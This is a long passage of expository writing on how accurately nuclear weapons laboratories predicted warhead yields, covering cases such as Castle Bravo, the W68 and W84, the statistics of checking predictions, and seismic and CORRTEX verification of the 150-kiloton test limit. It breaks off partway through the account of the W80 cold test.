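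The W84, the warhead for the ground-launched cruise missile, had not gone through such an upheaval. Engineers tested a production warhead only three years after the test that certified the final development version. In between, they made several small changes and judged that none would affect performance. The warhead they tested had spent a year in the field, and they modified it slightly to simulate ageing. The yield was lower than expected, and none of the known changes could account for the loss, singly or together.

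Livermore used another nuclear test to look for the cause of the W84 problem and to certify a fix. It considered the problem resolved, although it had not fully explained the fault. Miller and colleagues concluded that the production specifications must have left out something important, but they did not know what.

This kind of error makes predictions harder to check, because a laboratory's code may correctly calculate the device on the drawings while the factory builds a slightly different one. Comparing a sealed prediction with the test result would show that something was wrong, but not whether the fault lay in the physics or in the factory. If a laboratory cannot write down everything that matters about a warhead, it also cannot be sure that a rebuilt one is the same.

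### What the fourteen problem designs prove

In reply to Livermore's list of failures, Kidder examined 14 designs that opponents of a test ban often cited, and split them into a "Sixties Nine" and an "Eighties Five". He concluded that the 14 had "little if any relevance" to keeping the warheads in the 1987 stockpile reliable. Livermore's list had a fifteenth entry, which appears to be a recent case that the laboratory could not name publicly.

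Kidder has a good case on the older warheads. In his rebuttal of Rosengren, he argued that the laboratories had not adequately tested the W45, W47 and W52 before deploying them. The United States had voluntarily halted testing from 1958 to 1961, and several warheads entered service during the halt or just after it. Livermore's own history of the three fits Kidder's argument reasonably well. The laboratory developed the W45 partly during the halt. The halt also kept Livermore from making the W47 inherently safe, so it added a mechanical safety device, which later corroded and would have turned many of the warheads into duds.

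The 15 failures were also not all independent. By Livermore's account, seven designs had the same fault, an unexpected sensitivity to the radioactive ageing of their parts. Once the designers understood it, they could change the maintenance of all seven. Those seven are therefore closer to one event than to seven when estimating how often new kinds of problems appear. But a shared fault is more dangerous than an isolated one. Modern warheads had many features in common, as Miller and colleagues pointed out, so one overlooked effect could weaken a large part of the stockpile at once.

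Some entries on the list were not failed predictions. Livermore knowingly deployed the W79 artillery shell with less capability than the army wanted because it could not manufacture a complex part in time, and later used a nuclear test to certify another approach. No one judged the original B61 bomb unreliable, but its safety and security features had fallen behind current standards, and switching to an explosive less likely to go off by accident required a test. (A later test did reveal that the B61 was sensitive to cold.) Cases like these help show why a laboratory might want to keep testing, but not that it predicts badly.

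The W52 is harder for Kidder to set aside, even though it dates from the early 1960s. After two accidents killed six people at Los Alamos, the laboratory replaced the warhead's explosive. Testing was suspended at the time, so the designers relied on computer calculations and non-nuclear experiments. They were so confident in the result that they did not test the W52 immediately when testing resumed. It entered the stockpile in April 1962, and when they later tested one, it released too little energy to be militarily useful. Kidder could fairly call the W52 inadequately tested, but the same would be true of any warhead changed under a permanent ban. Its failure therefore weakens confidence in altering existing designs, though not in the designs themselves if they are left unchanged.

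Marsh, who sided with Kidder on reliability, took much the same position. He thought the laboratories should make no changes during a ban just to gain minor improvements in performance or safety, and should design new missiles around existing warheads. But leaving the W68 alone would not have avoided the problem, because its explosive was decomposing and the warhead had to change.

### Which tests count

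Livermore's objection about spare margin applies to only one of Kidder's groups, the first tests of new primaries. A complete set of tests above 1 kiloton would also include later tests, in which the designers had already trimmed a device or were trying it at extreme temperatures. Stockpile confidence tests use weapons as delivered to the armed forces. Good predictions of these tests would answer the objection directly, and they deserve more weight than good predictions of the first tests that Marsh singled out.

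Another advantage of the complete set is that Kidder defined it by date and size, so nobody could drop a test because it had gone badly. A checker using such a rule should select tests by predicted yield, not measured yield. Otherwise the record would leave out the worst failures, such as a device that should have given 20 kilotons but gave half a kiloton. The checker should also vary the starting and ending years to see whether the result changes.

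The number of tests also limits what the record can show. The United States was carrying out about 20 tests a year, so five years could supply up to about 100 predictions. If all 100 were independent and none missed, the miss rate would probably be no higher than 3 percent. If there had been one stockpile confidence test a year from 1979 to 1986, eight without a miss would still be consistent with a rate as high as 31 percent. The stockpile confidence tests are therefore the most relevant to the question but provide the weakest statistical evidence. Their record also included a miss, since Livermore itself described the W84 test that fell short as a stockpile confidence test.

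Livermore's "one-third" has a different weakness. It is the share of designs that needed a nuclear test after deployment, for any reason, over nearly thirty years, rather than the chance that a prediction will miss. Of the 11 designs that joined the stockpile after 1970, Livermore listed three, the W79, W80 and W84, as needing additional tests, and only the W80 and W84 had yielded less than predicted. Two out of 11 is 18 percent, but with so few designs the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 52 percent, a range too wide to give much support to either complacency or alarm.

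The two sides also meant different things by failure. The W68 missed its prediction, but Livermore considered its yield acceptable, with strict maintenance and some limits on the conditions of use. An admiral might say that such a warhead works, but someone checking whether the laboratory states its ranges honestly has to count it as a miss if the result fell outside the range. Marsh noticed a similar gap in a 1990 Department of Energy study, which concluded that the laboratories could probably rebuild most existing weapons but would need nuclear tests to certify them. He explained that to "certify" meant to specify the yield to within a small range. Someone who only needs to know that a warhead will explode with most of its intended force can accept much weaker evidence.

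On balance, Kidder had the stronger case about the existing stockpile. Even his opponents wrote that the weapons were highly reliable and that experienced staff could, for the time being, rebuild them to perform about as well as the originals. But Livermore's case was stronger on changes to the weapons. The W68 and W84 show that skilled people with recent test experience could make seemingly minor changes, predict the result and be wrong for reasons they could not find afterwards.

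A panel with security clearances could have helped resolve the dispute by listing the logarithmic error of every prediction for each design, in the order of the tests. The errors should grow as a design moves from its first test to production if Livermore was right about shrinking margins, but stay small throughout, including in the tests at extreme temperatures, if Kidder was right about robustness.

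### Whether the skill would last

The largest remaining disagreement was about how much predictions depended on the designers' judgement. Miller and colleagues regarded weapon design as mostly an empirical craft, in which senior designers reviewed younger designers' calculations and corrected them from experience. If they were right, a good record of predictions depends on the team's skill as much as on its computers, and may not continue after the team retires. They expected this judgement to decay without tests, perhaps in as little as three to five years, as they believed it had during the testing halt of 1958 to 1961. They wrote that computer calculations might never be able to replace nuclear tests.

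Kidder wanted the government to start preparing for a ban, and Congress adopted his main recommendation. A law for the 1989 budget year ordered the Department of Energy to set up a "readiness" programme of inspections, non-explosive tests, reserves of materials and continued research. Marsh credits Kidder's reports and testimony with providing the technical basis for the 1992 law that halted American testing.

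The halt in testing has in effect been a test of Livermore's forecast. Miller, the 1987 report's lead author, later wrote in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that the United States had retained confidence in its warheads since 1992 without any test that produced a nuclear yield. He credited the programme of experiments and computing that replaced the tests. His statement counts against the three-to-five-year estimate. However, it is evidence about confidence, which can survive a loss of skill if nothing exposes the loss, and no full test has checked anyone's predictions in that time.

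### Castle Bravo and missing physics

The most famous bad prediction in the archive was for Castle Bravo, a test on 1 March 1954 in which the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Shrimp at Bikini Atoll. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers' best guess was 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew later died.

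Most of the lithium in the bomb's fusion fuel was lithium-7, and the rest was lithium-6. The designers counted on lithium-6 and treated lithium-7 as essentially inert, but fast neutrons from fusion could split lithium-7 and produce tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. The designers left this reaction out of their calculation, so their stated range did not allow for it.

The other tests in the series show what happened once they knew about lithium-7. The yields are in megatons, with the stated ranges in brackets:

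| Test, in order | Original prediction | Prediction after Bravo | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 (4–8) | – | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 |
| Koon | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 |
| Yankee | – | 9.5 (7.5–15) | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 |

Only one of the five original ranges contained the result. Four of the five revised ranges did, but the designers had made them much wider. For Union, the top of the range went from 6 to 18 times the bottom.

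Designers learn from a surprise about the effect that caused it, but this does not help them predict the next one. After Bravo, correcting the known error greatly improved the prediction for Romeo, whose fuel was mostly lithium-7, but made the predictions for Koon and Nectar worse. Koon, the first hydrogen bomb designed by the laboratory that became Livermore, fizzled because neutrons from its primary heated the second stage too early. The designers had raised their prediction for Koon by half after Bravo, and its yield was about a fourteenth of the new figure. Nectar's yield was within about 6 percent of its original prediction, and the revision moved the prediction further from the actual yield.

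### Hindcasts and withheld tests

Once the designers knew about lithium-7, they could add its reaction to their calculation of Bravo's yield and bring the result closer to 15 megatons, but that would only be a hindcast. Romeo was much better evidence that they had understood the problem, because they revised their prediction of its yield before they fired it.

Under a test ban, nearly all comparisons between a warhead code and a full explosion are hindcasts. The designers also have good reasons to adjust their codes to old tests. Miller and colleagues explained that the codes only approximated the physics, left out some fine detail, and carried early errors into every later stage of the explosion. The designers therefore "normalized" their calculations to experiments, meaning they adjusted them to match the measurements. This can improve a code, but it can also hide the code's errors.

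A made-up example shows how. Suppose a laboratory has tested four devices that differ in only one setting. At settings 1, 2, 3 and 4, they yielded 10, 14, 15 and 19 kilotons. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so the laboratory can make it pass exactly through all four results. A straight line has only two, and the best-fitting line misses by up to 0.9 kilotons. The curve therefore does better on these hindcasts, but at setting 5 it predicts 32 kilotons, while the line predicts 21.5. The laboratory cannot tell from the four old results which prediction is right. The curve's perfect fit is no reason to prefer it, since it would have fitted any four results equally well.

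Suppose a checker had hidden the fourth test. A curve through the first three results, with three adjustable numbers, predicts 13 kilotons at setting 4, and the best straight line through them predicts 18. The hidden result was 19, so the curve is off by 6 kilotons and the line by 1. Withholding one old test reveals a problem that could not be seen from agreement with all the old tests.

A checker with access to the archive could do this on a larger scale. The checker chooses which tests to withhold and locks away their results. The laboratory tunes its code to the remaining tests, freezes it, and submits predictions with ranges for the withheld ones. The checker then unlocks the results and scores the predictions as it would score blind ones.

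To learn how the code handles something new, the checker should withhold a whole family of tests, such as every test of one design or every test at low temperature. If the checker picks tests at random instead, most will closely resemble tests that the laboratory used for tuning, and the exercise will measure how well the code interpolates between familiar cases. Withholding every test of a warhead with a replacement explosive would come closer to the situation Livermore faced with the W68.

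Old results are hard to hide from the people who produced them, though. A designer who remembers that a device fizzled will look for a reason, even without seeing the file. Earlier designers may also have adjusted the code to fit the test that the checker is now withholding. The checker can reduce these problems by giving the work to newer staff, starting from an older version of the code, or asking for measurements that nobody used in the tuning. Even then, a withheld test is not as good as a new one. Once the laboratory has seen its score and adjusted the code again, the test is part of the tuning and cannot be reused as a check.

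A checker can learn more from even an ordinary hindcast by asking how the laboratory obtained it. The most useful questions are how many numbers the designers adjusted and whether they had measured any of them in separate laboratory experiments. It also matters whether the same values work for every device, because if each design needs its own correction, the designers will have to guess the next one.

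A failed hindcast is stronger evidence than a successful one, because a laboratory that already knows the result can adjust its code to match it. If it still cannot reproduce the result, something is missing. In 1987 Livermore could not explain the low yields of the W68 and W84, and no one could reproduce the W80's cold failure from basic physics. For anyone deciding how far to trust the codes of the time, these three failures deserved more attention than the many old tests the codes had matched.

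The National Research Council's *Review of the DOE National Security Labs* (2009) is an outside review, in the form of a letter report, of how the laboratories used archival nuclear test data. The committee behind it was formed to evaluate the laboratories' method of comparing margins with uncertainties, which relies on codes that old tests have helped to shape. The last American test was in 1992, so the archive cannot provide a withheld test of today's warheads at their present age.

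## Measuring another country's tests under the 150-kiloton limit

From 1976, when the United States and the Soviet Union both began to observe the 150-kiloton limit, each had to judge the other's tests from what its own instruments detected.

Both governments accepted from the start that a developer cannot predict a yield exactly. Under an agreed understanding sent to the Senate with the treaty in July 1976, one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them (reprinted in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress). *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that people called this the "whoops" clause. The understanding put no figure on "slight" and gave no way of showing that a breach was unintended.

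The allowance mattered because even a good laboratory would need it. Suppose a laboratory's predictions are unbiased and have an uncertainty factor of 1.1. If it designs every device for exactly 150 kilotons, half will exceed the limit. To cut the breaches to one in 40, it has to aim for 136 kilotons. The rival country knows neither the target nor the true yield, and has only a measurement with its own error.

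### From ground motion to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves. Analysts measure the size of a wave at many distant stations, correct for distance, take the logarithm and average the results to get a magnitude, M. They then convert it to a yield with a formula:

M = A + B log(yield) + site correction

The logarithm is to base 10, and A and B are constants fitted to explosions of known yield. The United States fitted them to its own tests in Nevada and to French tests in the Sahara, and kept the values secret.

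The Office of Technology Assessment gives a public formula for Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust. By this formula, yields of 75, 150 and 300 kilotons produce magnitudes of 5.76, 6.00 and 6.22. Doubling the yield adds less than a quarter of a unit, so a magnitude error of that size makes the yield estimate wrong by a factor of two. The United States relied mainly on P waves, the first to arrive. A single station's P-wave magnitude is typically off by 0.3 to 0.4 units, or by 0.1 to 0.15 once analysts have corrected for effects particular to that station. Averaging over many stations reduces the error further.

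Averaging cannot fix a wrong site correction, because that error is the same at every station. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly, so an explosion there looks bigger than the same explosion in Nevada. The same effect appeared in 1965, when the United States exploded a device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island. It announced a yield of 80 kilotons, but applying the Nevada formula to the P-wave magnitude gave 300 kilotons.

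Without a Soviet test of known yield, seismologists had to estimate the correction indirectly. They compared P-wave magnitudes with surface-wave magnitudes at both sites, because surface waves largely bypass the hot rock. The data from the two sites were offset by 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. If P waves follow roughly the same slope as the Lg formula near 150 kilotons, leaving out a correction of 0.35 would make Soviet tests appear to have nearly three times their actual yield.

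The better remedy was calibration, which means recording the waves from an explosion at the site whose yield is known by other means. Under the treaty's original protocol, the two sides were to exchange the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area once they had ratified it. But the Senate held back, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, and so the data that might have eased the doubt did not change hands until June 1988. (Many experts questioned how much such data would be worth anyway, since the protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields the other declared.)

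### The factor of two

The American government put the uncertainty factor of its seismic estimates at 2. This means that for a 150-kiloton test, 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half would fall between about 118 and 190.

Combining different kinds of wave improves the estimate if their errors are independent. With Z methods, each with an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

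F = exp(ln K ÷ √Z)

Combining two methods that each have an uncertainty factor of 2 reduces the factor to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. At the Nevada site, yield estimates had an uncertainty factor of 1.45 from P waves alone, 1.74 from Lg waves and 2.13 from a measure based on surface waves. A weighted average of the three had a factor of 1.33. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the same approach would achieve a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 at the Soviet site without calibration, and 1.3 with it.

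*Statistical Analysis of Yield Calibration Curves at NTS* (Garbin, 1989), a separate analysis from the Sandia laboratory, allows a rough check by comparing seismic estimates with official yields for 253 Nevada tests. Its factors are for one standard deviation, so they have to be raised to the power 1.96 to be comparable with the others here. This changes the factor from 1.21 to 1.45 for tests of 80 to 250 kilotons, and from 1.66 to 2.7 for tests below 20 kilotons. Sandia's best historical record, from years of comparing each test with similar ones nearby, was 1.16, which becomes 1.34.

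That last figure agrees well with the 1.3 claimed for a calibrated site, but Garbin regarded it as the best Sandia could do and thought such detailed data would probably not be available for a foreign test site. He also left out tests whose estimates were wrong by more than a factor of four, which makes his figures look slightly better than they should.

### The cautious correction

As soon as the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a site correction. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating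 a Soviet test.

If the right correction is 0.35 units and analysts apply half of it, the slope of the Lg formula implies that they will overestimate every Soviet yield by about 70 percent. They would put a test of exactly 150 kilotons at roughly 250. The panel's caution made the United States less likely to miss a violation but much more likely to see violations that had not happened. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine blame the low correction, and Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, had already traced the claims of cheating to the neglected differences between the two sites.

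The government raised the correction several times as evidence came in. With a correction somewhat below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests still had estimated yields above the limit. The same method put about as many American tests above it. Any state that tests up to a limit will produce some readings above it. If 20 devices all yield exactly 150 kilotons and the measurements have a factor-of-2 uncertainty, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will read 225 or more.

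The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues recalculated the yields of the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986, using a correction of 0.35, and got 140 to 161 kilotons, with an average of 150. Because this result assumes the correction is right, it cannot confirm it. But Livermore, which was not seeking tighter test bans, also concluded from its own statistical studies that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

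Those who suspected cheating also pointed out that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew noticeably about two years after the two sides signed the treaty, as if the Soviet Union had first tested at the limit and then gone past it. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the Soviet Union may instead have moved its large tests there from its Arctic site. It also notes that in 1987 the Soviet Union offered to let Americans calibrate the Kazakh site. Calibration improves estimates of old tests as well as new ones, so the offer would have been strange for a country that had been cheating there for years. The American government's February 1990 report dropped the word "likely" and referred only to what "past evidence suggested".

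### Why the uncertainty was not room to cheat

In early 1987 Robert Barker, who led the American team in the testing talks, explained the factor of two to the Senate. He said a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have an actual yield as high as 300. A senator could easily conclude from this that the Soviet Union could test at twice the limit and almost certainly appear to comply.

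Only 5 percent of measurements fall outside the factor-of-two range, and half of those are too high, so a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or below. It would be equally likely to be measured above 600 kilotons. The chance of two such tests both being measured at 150 or below is about one in 1,600, and for three tests it is about one in 64,000. Random error does not help a state cheat, because the state cannot know in advance which way the error will go.

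Barker's side had a point about single tests. Because the readings are known to be inexact, a reading slightly above 150 kilotons would not support a credible accusation. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to policing a speed limit, where nobody gets a ticket for going slightly over, and suggested that a violation would be likely only at a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test has about one chance in ten of reading below 190. Officials argued that even an occasional test of 300 to 450 kilotons would matter, because most warheads on Soviet long-range missiles by then had yields of around 500.

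A programme of such tests would be much harder to hide. There is only about a one-in-a-hundred chance that two tests at 300 kilotons would both be measured below 190. A country committing a smaller violation, with ten tests at 200 kilotons, would have about a three-in-four chance of at least one reading above 300.

An American site correction that was too large, by contrast, would have caused a systematic error. The estimated yield of every Soviet test would have been too low, and a Soviet government that knew this could have repeatedly exceeded the limit while appearing to comply. This risk is the best defence of the panel's caution in 1977, but calibrating the site would have reduced it without inflating the yield estimates.

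### A cable beside the bomb

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site with a system called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). It works because a larger explosion drives a faster shock wave through the rock. The recording unit is about the size of a suitcase, according to the *Science* article *Test ban compliance*.

*Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) gives the fullest technical account. For a test near 150 kilotons, inspectors drill a second hole about 10 metres from the device's hole, to a depth of around 650 metres, and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable from the bottom up. A recorder sends a pulse down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds, and each pulse bounces back from the crushed end. Analysts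 use the pulse's travel time to work out how much cable is left, and from that they calculate the radius of the shock wave at each moment.

They then fit a formula from the Los Alamos laboratory to the measurements:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t ÷ W^(1/3))^0.475

Here R is the radius in metres, W the yield in kilotons and t the time since the explosion in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the shock wave has travelled 14.1 metres from a 100-kiloton explosion and 15.1 metres from a 150-kiloton one, so an error of one metre in the position of the cable shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. At a given time, the yield rises as the 5.7th power of the radius, so a 1 percent error in the radius produces an error of nearly 6 percent in the yield. Surveyors therefore have to measure the distance between two holes to well under a metre, at a depth of more than half a kilometre.

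The type of rock can also make yield estimates wrong. The Los Alamos formula was fitted to past American tests, nearly all in Nevada. It works during a short interval when the type of rock happens to make little difference. Nobody fully understood why that interval exists, and it is absent in some other kinds of rock. For one small test in loose sediment, the formula gave about 60 percent of the true yield. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton test in granite, it gave an average of 110 kilotons when analysts used all the data from a 4.5-millisecond window and 60 kilotons when they used a narrower window. They knew which window to use because they had data from earlier tests of similar size in similar rock.

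The measured yield also depends on how the host country sets up the test. The device sits in a canister that can be 15 metres long, and van der Vink and Paine report that placing the device at one end can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. The host therefore has to accept limits on how it sets up the test and let foreign staff stay at its test site for about ten weeks.

The State Department said that CORRTEX was accurate to within 15 percent in Nevada, and expected an uncertainty factor of 1.3 at the Soviet site for tests above 50 kilotons. This forecast rested on four Nevada trials with the cable in a separate hole. If those trials had shown a factor of exactly 1.3, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true factor would have run from 1.16 to 2.7. The government also had relevant experience from about 100 tests with the cable in the same hole as the device and several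 dozen with an older kind of cable system, but none of these took place at the Soviet site.

### The administration's case

The administration argued that distant seismic stations could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough for the treaty to be verified. Seismologists, in Barker's words, had "no hard data" on Soviet yields, only extrapolations from tests in other rock. A cable beside the device would avoid the disputed site correction, and engineers could design the recorder not to pick up secrets about the bomb. Outside the political argument, Garbin thought that the cable method seemed to measure individual American tests better than seismology did and needed less calibration, provided the cable was accurately placed.

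Officials also called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement. Lamb rejected this because CORRTEX and seismic methods both estimate the yield from how an explosion moves rock, and both can be biased.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than seismology at a well-calibrated site, because both would measure yield to within a factor of about 1.3. It suggested using CORRTEX to calibrate the Soviet site, after which teams would not need to keep going there. At a hearing in June 1988, administration witnesses called the study flawed. The committee asked for technical evidence but received none, and its chairman complained about this in a foreword to the printed record.

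It was also unclear why anyone needed an uncertainty factor as low as 1.3. In 1974 the Nixon administration had accepted a factor of 2, defined by a 90 percent range, which is about 2.3 by the later convention, or 2.5 according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The new standard matched the accuracy expected of CORRTEX, and Lamb wondered whether the government had chosen it for that reason. At a factor of 1.3, a 164-kiloton test has only one chance in four of appearing to comply, which is very strict for a treaty under which one or two slight breaches a year were excused.

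Van der Vink and Paine believe that the real purpose was to delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX works only when the host announces a test and lets the checkers in, so it cannot detect secret tests, and negotiating over it took up years that could have been spent negotiating a ban. Neither man was neutral. Van der Vink had directed the study that the administration attacked, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But they can cite Frank Gaffney, a former Defense Department official who opposed a ban. He wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues for the reason van der Vink and Paine give.

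Whatever the motive, the technical disagreement was narrower than it sounded. A joint experiment could test whether seismology matched CORRTEX after a calibration that had not yet been done, and whether CORRTEX worked in Kazakhstan as well as in Nevada.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on such an experiment in December 1987. Each country would explode its own device near the 150-kiloton limit, and both countries would measure each explosion with cables and distant seismic stations. Twenty specialists from each side visited the other's test site in January 1988. The agreement that followed was 105 pages long.

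The Soviet Union originally proposed that each side bring its own device to the other's site, which would have given the visitors an estimate of the yield that depended on neither method. The final plan dropped this idea. Instead, the two sides agreed to treat the reading from a cable in the device's own hole as the true yield, which made one version of the cable method the standard for judging the other methods.

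The first explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and was designed to yield about 140 kilotons. According to the Washington Post, measurements from the two CORRTEX cables put the yield at about 155 and 163 kilotons. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, as planned. Its headline was about American CORRTEX registering an American "violation". Lamb cites press reports that the American seismic network also measured about 140. The American ambassador to the talks said the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it.

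Lamb calculated that if the device yielded 140 kilotons and CORRTEX was as accurate in Nevada as the State Department said, two such high readings would occur together only about once in 300 tries. His figure assumes that the two errors were independent, but both cables were responding to the same explosion in the same rock, so a single anomaly could have raised both readings. The odds were probably nearer to the one in 40 that he gave for the higher reading alone. Even that reading is only 16 percent above 140 kilotons, well within a factor of 1.3. Kearsarge therefore did not discredit CORRTEX, though it did cast doubt on the claim that seismology was the weaker method. The Department of Energy reportedly decided to settle the matter by analysing the radioactive debris, a method with an uncertainty factor of about 1.1.

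In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests in Kazakhstan, giving seismology a little more support. A seismic station in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of the more recent tests, and all four measurements were within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields. Four tests are weak evidence for seismology's accuracy, just as they were for CORRTEX's. The American government had better data, from the matching Soviet explosion and five earlier Soviet tests, but refused to release it.

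### How much of the error is the developer's

Suppose the rival wants to know how well the developer predicts its own tests, and the developer seals a prediction before each one. The rival can compare each prediction only with the reading from its own instrument, so the difference includes both the developer's prediction error and the instrument's measurement error.

If the two errors are independent, their squares add when they are expressed as logarithms. Take an instrument with a factor of 1.3 and a developer whose predictions are truly good to a factor of 1.1:

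combined factor = exp(√((ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.1)²)) = exp(√(0.0688 + 0.0091)) = 1.32

A developer with perfect predictions would still show a combined factor of 1.30 because of the instrument's error. The rival would need about 800 tests to tell this developer from one with a true factor of 1.1. A worse developer, with a true factor of 1.3, would show a combined factor of 1.45. The rival would need 38 tests to tell this developer from the one with a true factor of 1.1, if it accepts a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing the better developer and a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing the worse one.

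The number of tests depends heavily on the instrument:

| Instrument | Its factor | Spread if developer's true factor is 1.1 | Spread if it is 1.3 | Tests needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of radioactive debris | 1.1 | 1.14 | 1.32 | 7 |
| CORRTEX as claimed, or calibrated seismology | 1.3 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 38 |
| Three seismic methods, no calibration | 1.5 | 1.52 | 1.62 | about 140 |
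| Seismology as the US government described it | 2.0 | 2.01 | 2.10 | about 900 |

Developers analyse the debris from their own tests, so a domestic panel that can see the results might reach a verdict after seven tests. A rival can rarely do this, because debris analysis requires access to the site and can reveal how the bomb works. With CORRTEX, a rival would need 38 tests, more than any single warhead design was ever likely to provide. At the American rate of the mid-1980s, 38 tests would take about two and a half years, even if every test were large enough to measure.

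These numbers also assume that the rival knows exactly how accurate its instrument is. If the instrument's true factor were 1.33 rather than 1.30, a developer with perfect predictions would show a larger spread than the example's developer with a factor of 1.1. After four trials, nobody knew CORRTEX's accuracy nearly that precisely.

Bias is easier to measure than scatter. With an instrument factor of 1.3, ten tests fix the average gap between prediction and reading to within about 10 percent. But the rival cannot tell from the gap whether the developer predicts too low or the instrument reads too high. If the Soviet laboratories had sealed perfect predictions in the late 1970s, those predictions would have looked badly wrong against the American readings every time, because the site correction was too low.

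A rival's instrument is much more useful for catching a large mistake than a small one. If a developer predicts 140 kilotons and the instrument has an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading below 108 or above 182 kilotons is strong evidence that something went wrong. A single test would very probably have exposed a warhead that gave half its predicted yield, as the W45 and B43 did, or a surprise on the scale of Castle Bravo.

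## Experiments on parts and at reduced scale

Since 1992 the American laboratories have had no new yields to compare with their predictions. They test what policy still allows, mainly materials, components and implosions that stop short of a chain reaction, and use computer codes to calculate how a whole warhead would perform. An outside checker has to decide how far the experiments support that calculation.

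### The validation ladder

Validation means comparing a code's results with measurements. Engineers usually do it in stages. They start with single physical effects, move on to materials and components, and then test several parts working together, which weapons scientists call an integral experiment. The final stage is a test of the complete system under the conditions that matter, but this stage is unavailable for a warhead.

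| Rung | Example for a warhead | What it leaves unobserved |
|---|---|---|
| One physical effect | A shock wave hitting a column of gas | The temperatures, pressures and materials of a weapon |
| Material or component | Plutonium under high pressure at a laser facility | How the parts affect one another |
| Combined experiment | An implosion without a chain reaction | The nuclear explosion itself |
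| Whole system | A nuclear test | Not available since 1992 |

Getting a code to agree with even the simplest kind of experiment can take years. *Code Validation Experiments* (Fishbine, 2002) describes a tabletop experiment at Los Alamos in which Robert Benjamin's team sent a shock wave through a column of heavy gas 6 millimetres wide and photographed the gas as it broke up. Instabilities of this kind can spoil an implosion. Cindy Zoldi, then a doctoral student, simulated the experiment with a code called RAGE, and the simulated peak gas speeds were about twice the measured ones. The team took about two years to bring the simulated and measured speeds within 10 to 15 percent of each other.

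Several of the errors were outside the code. The camera was too coarse, and the first comparison left out a small extra velocity that the gas picked up from vortices behind the shock. Zoldi had also found that the code matched the experiment better if she assumed a blurrier edge between the gas column and the air than the first measurements indicated. Later measurements confirmed the blurrier edge. This is better evidence for the code than the final match in speeds, because Zoldi made the assumption before those measurements. The code still could not reproduce the fine ripples that appeared late in the experiment and led to turbulent mixing.

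The laboratories also rely on two kinds of implosion experiment that come closer to a full nuclear test. In a hydrodynamic experiment, scientists implode a mock primary in which another metal replaces the plutonium, and they take x-ray pictures of it. The pictures show the shape and timing of the implosion at full scale, but not how real plutonium would behave. Subcritical experiments use real plutonium, but they show only how the metal moves, not the explosion that would follow in a weapon. Reis and colleagues point out that instruments now record both kinds of experiment far more precisely than was possible when nuclear testing was legal.

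The codes are weakest near the conditions that permitted experiments cannot reproduce. When a National Academies committee reviewed the laboratories' computing in the early 2010s, the developers acknowledged that they could not yet robustly predict some key phenomena without adjusting the code to match experiments on the particular problem. One was boost, in which fusion fuel inside the primary increases the energy from fission. No permitted experiment on a warhead's parts reproduces boost.

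The committee also heard about an exercise in which laboratory staff calculated an implosion while varying the numbers in a given physical model, the choice of model, and the numerical method. All three changed the result, but the numbers in the model mattered least. A laboratory that estimates its uncertainty only by varying those numbers would therefore miss the larger sources of error. Newer models are not always better. When the staff replaced an old description of how a material responds to pressure with a more modern one, the results became less accurate.

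A researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory who used to run such codes recalls how easily they gave wrong answers. The researcher recommends integral experiments as close as possible to real conditions, because parts can interact in ways that nobody would expect from studying them separately.

### The W80's cold test

The W80, a warhead for air-launched cruise missiles, passed every check short of a full-scale nuclear test in the cold. Its designers had run extensive hydrodynamic tests on the primary, including some at the lowest temperature at which the weapon had to work, and saw no sign of trouble. Earlier nuclear tests had succeeded, and extensive computer modelling also predicted success. The warhead was ready for deployment when the laboratory carried out the cold test as a final proof.

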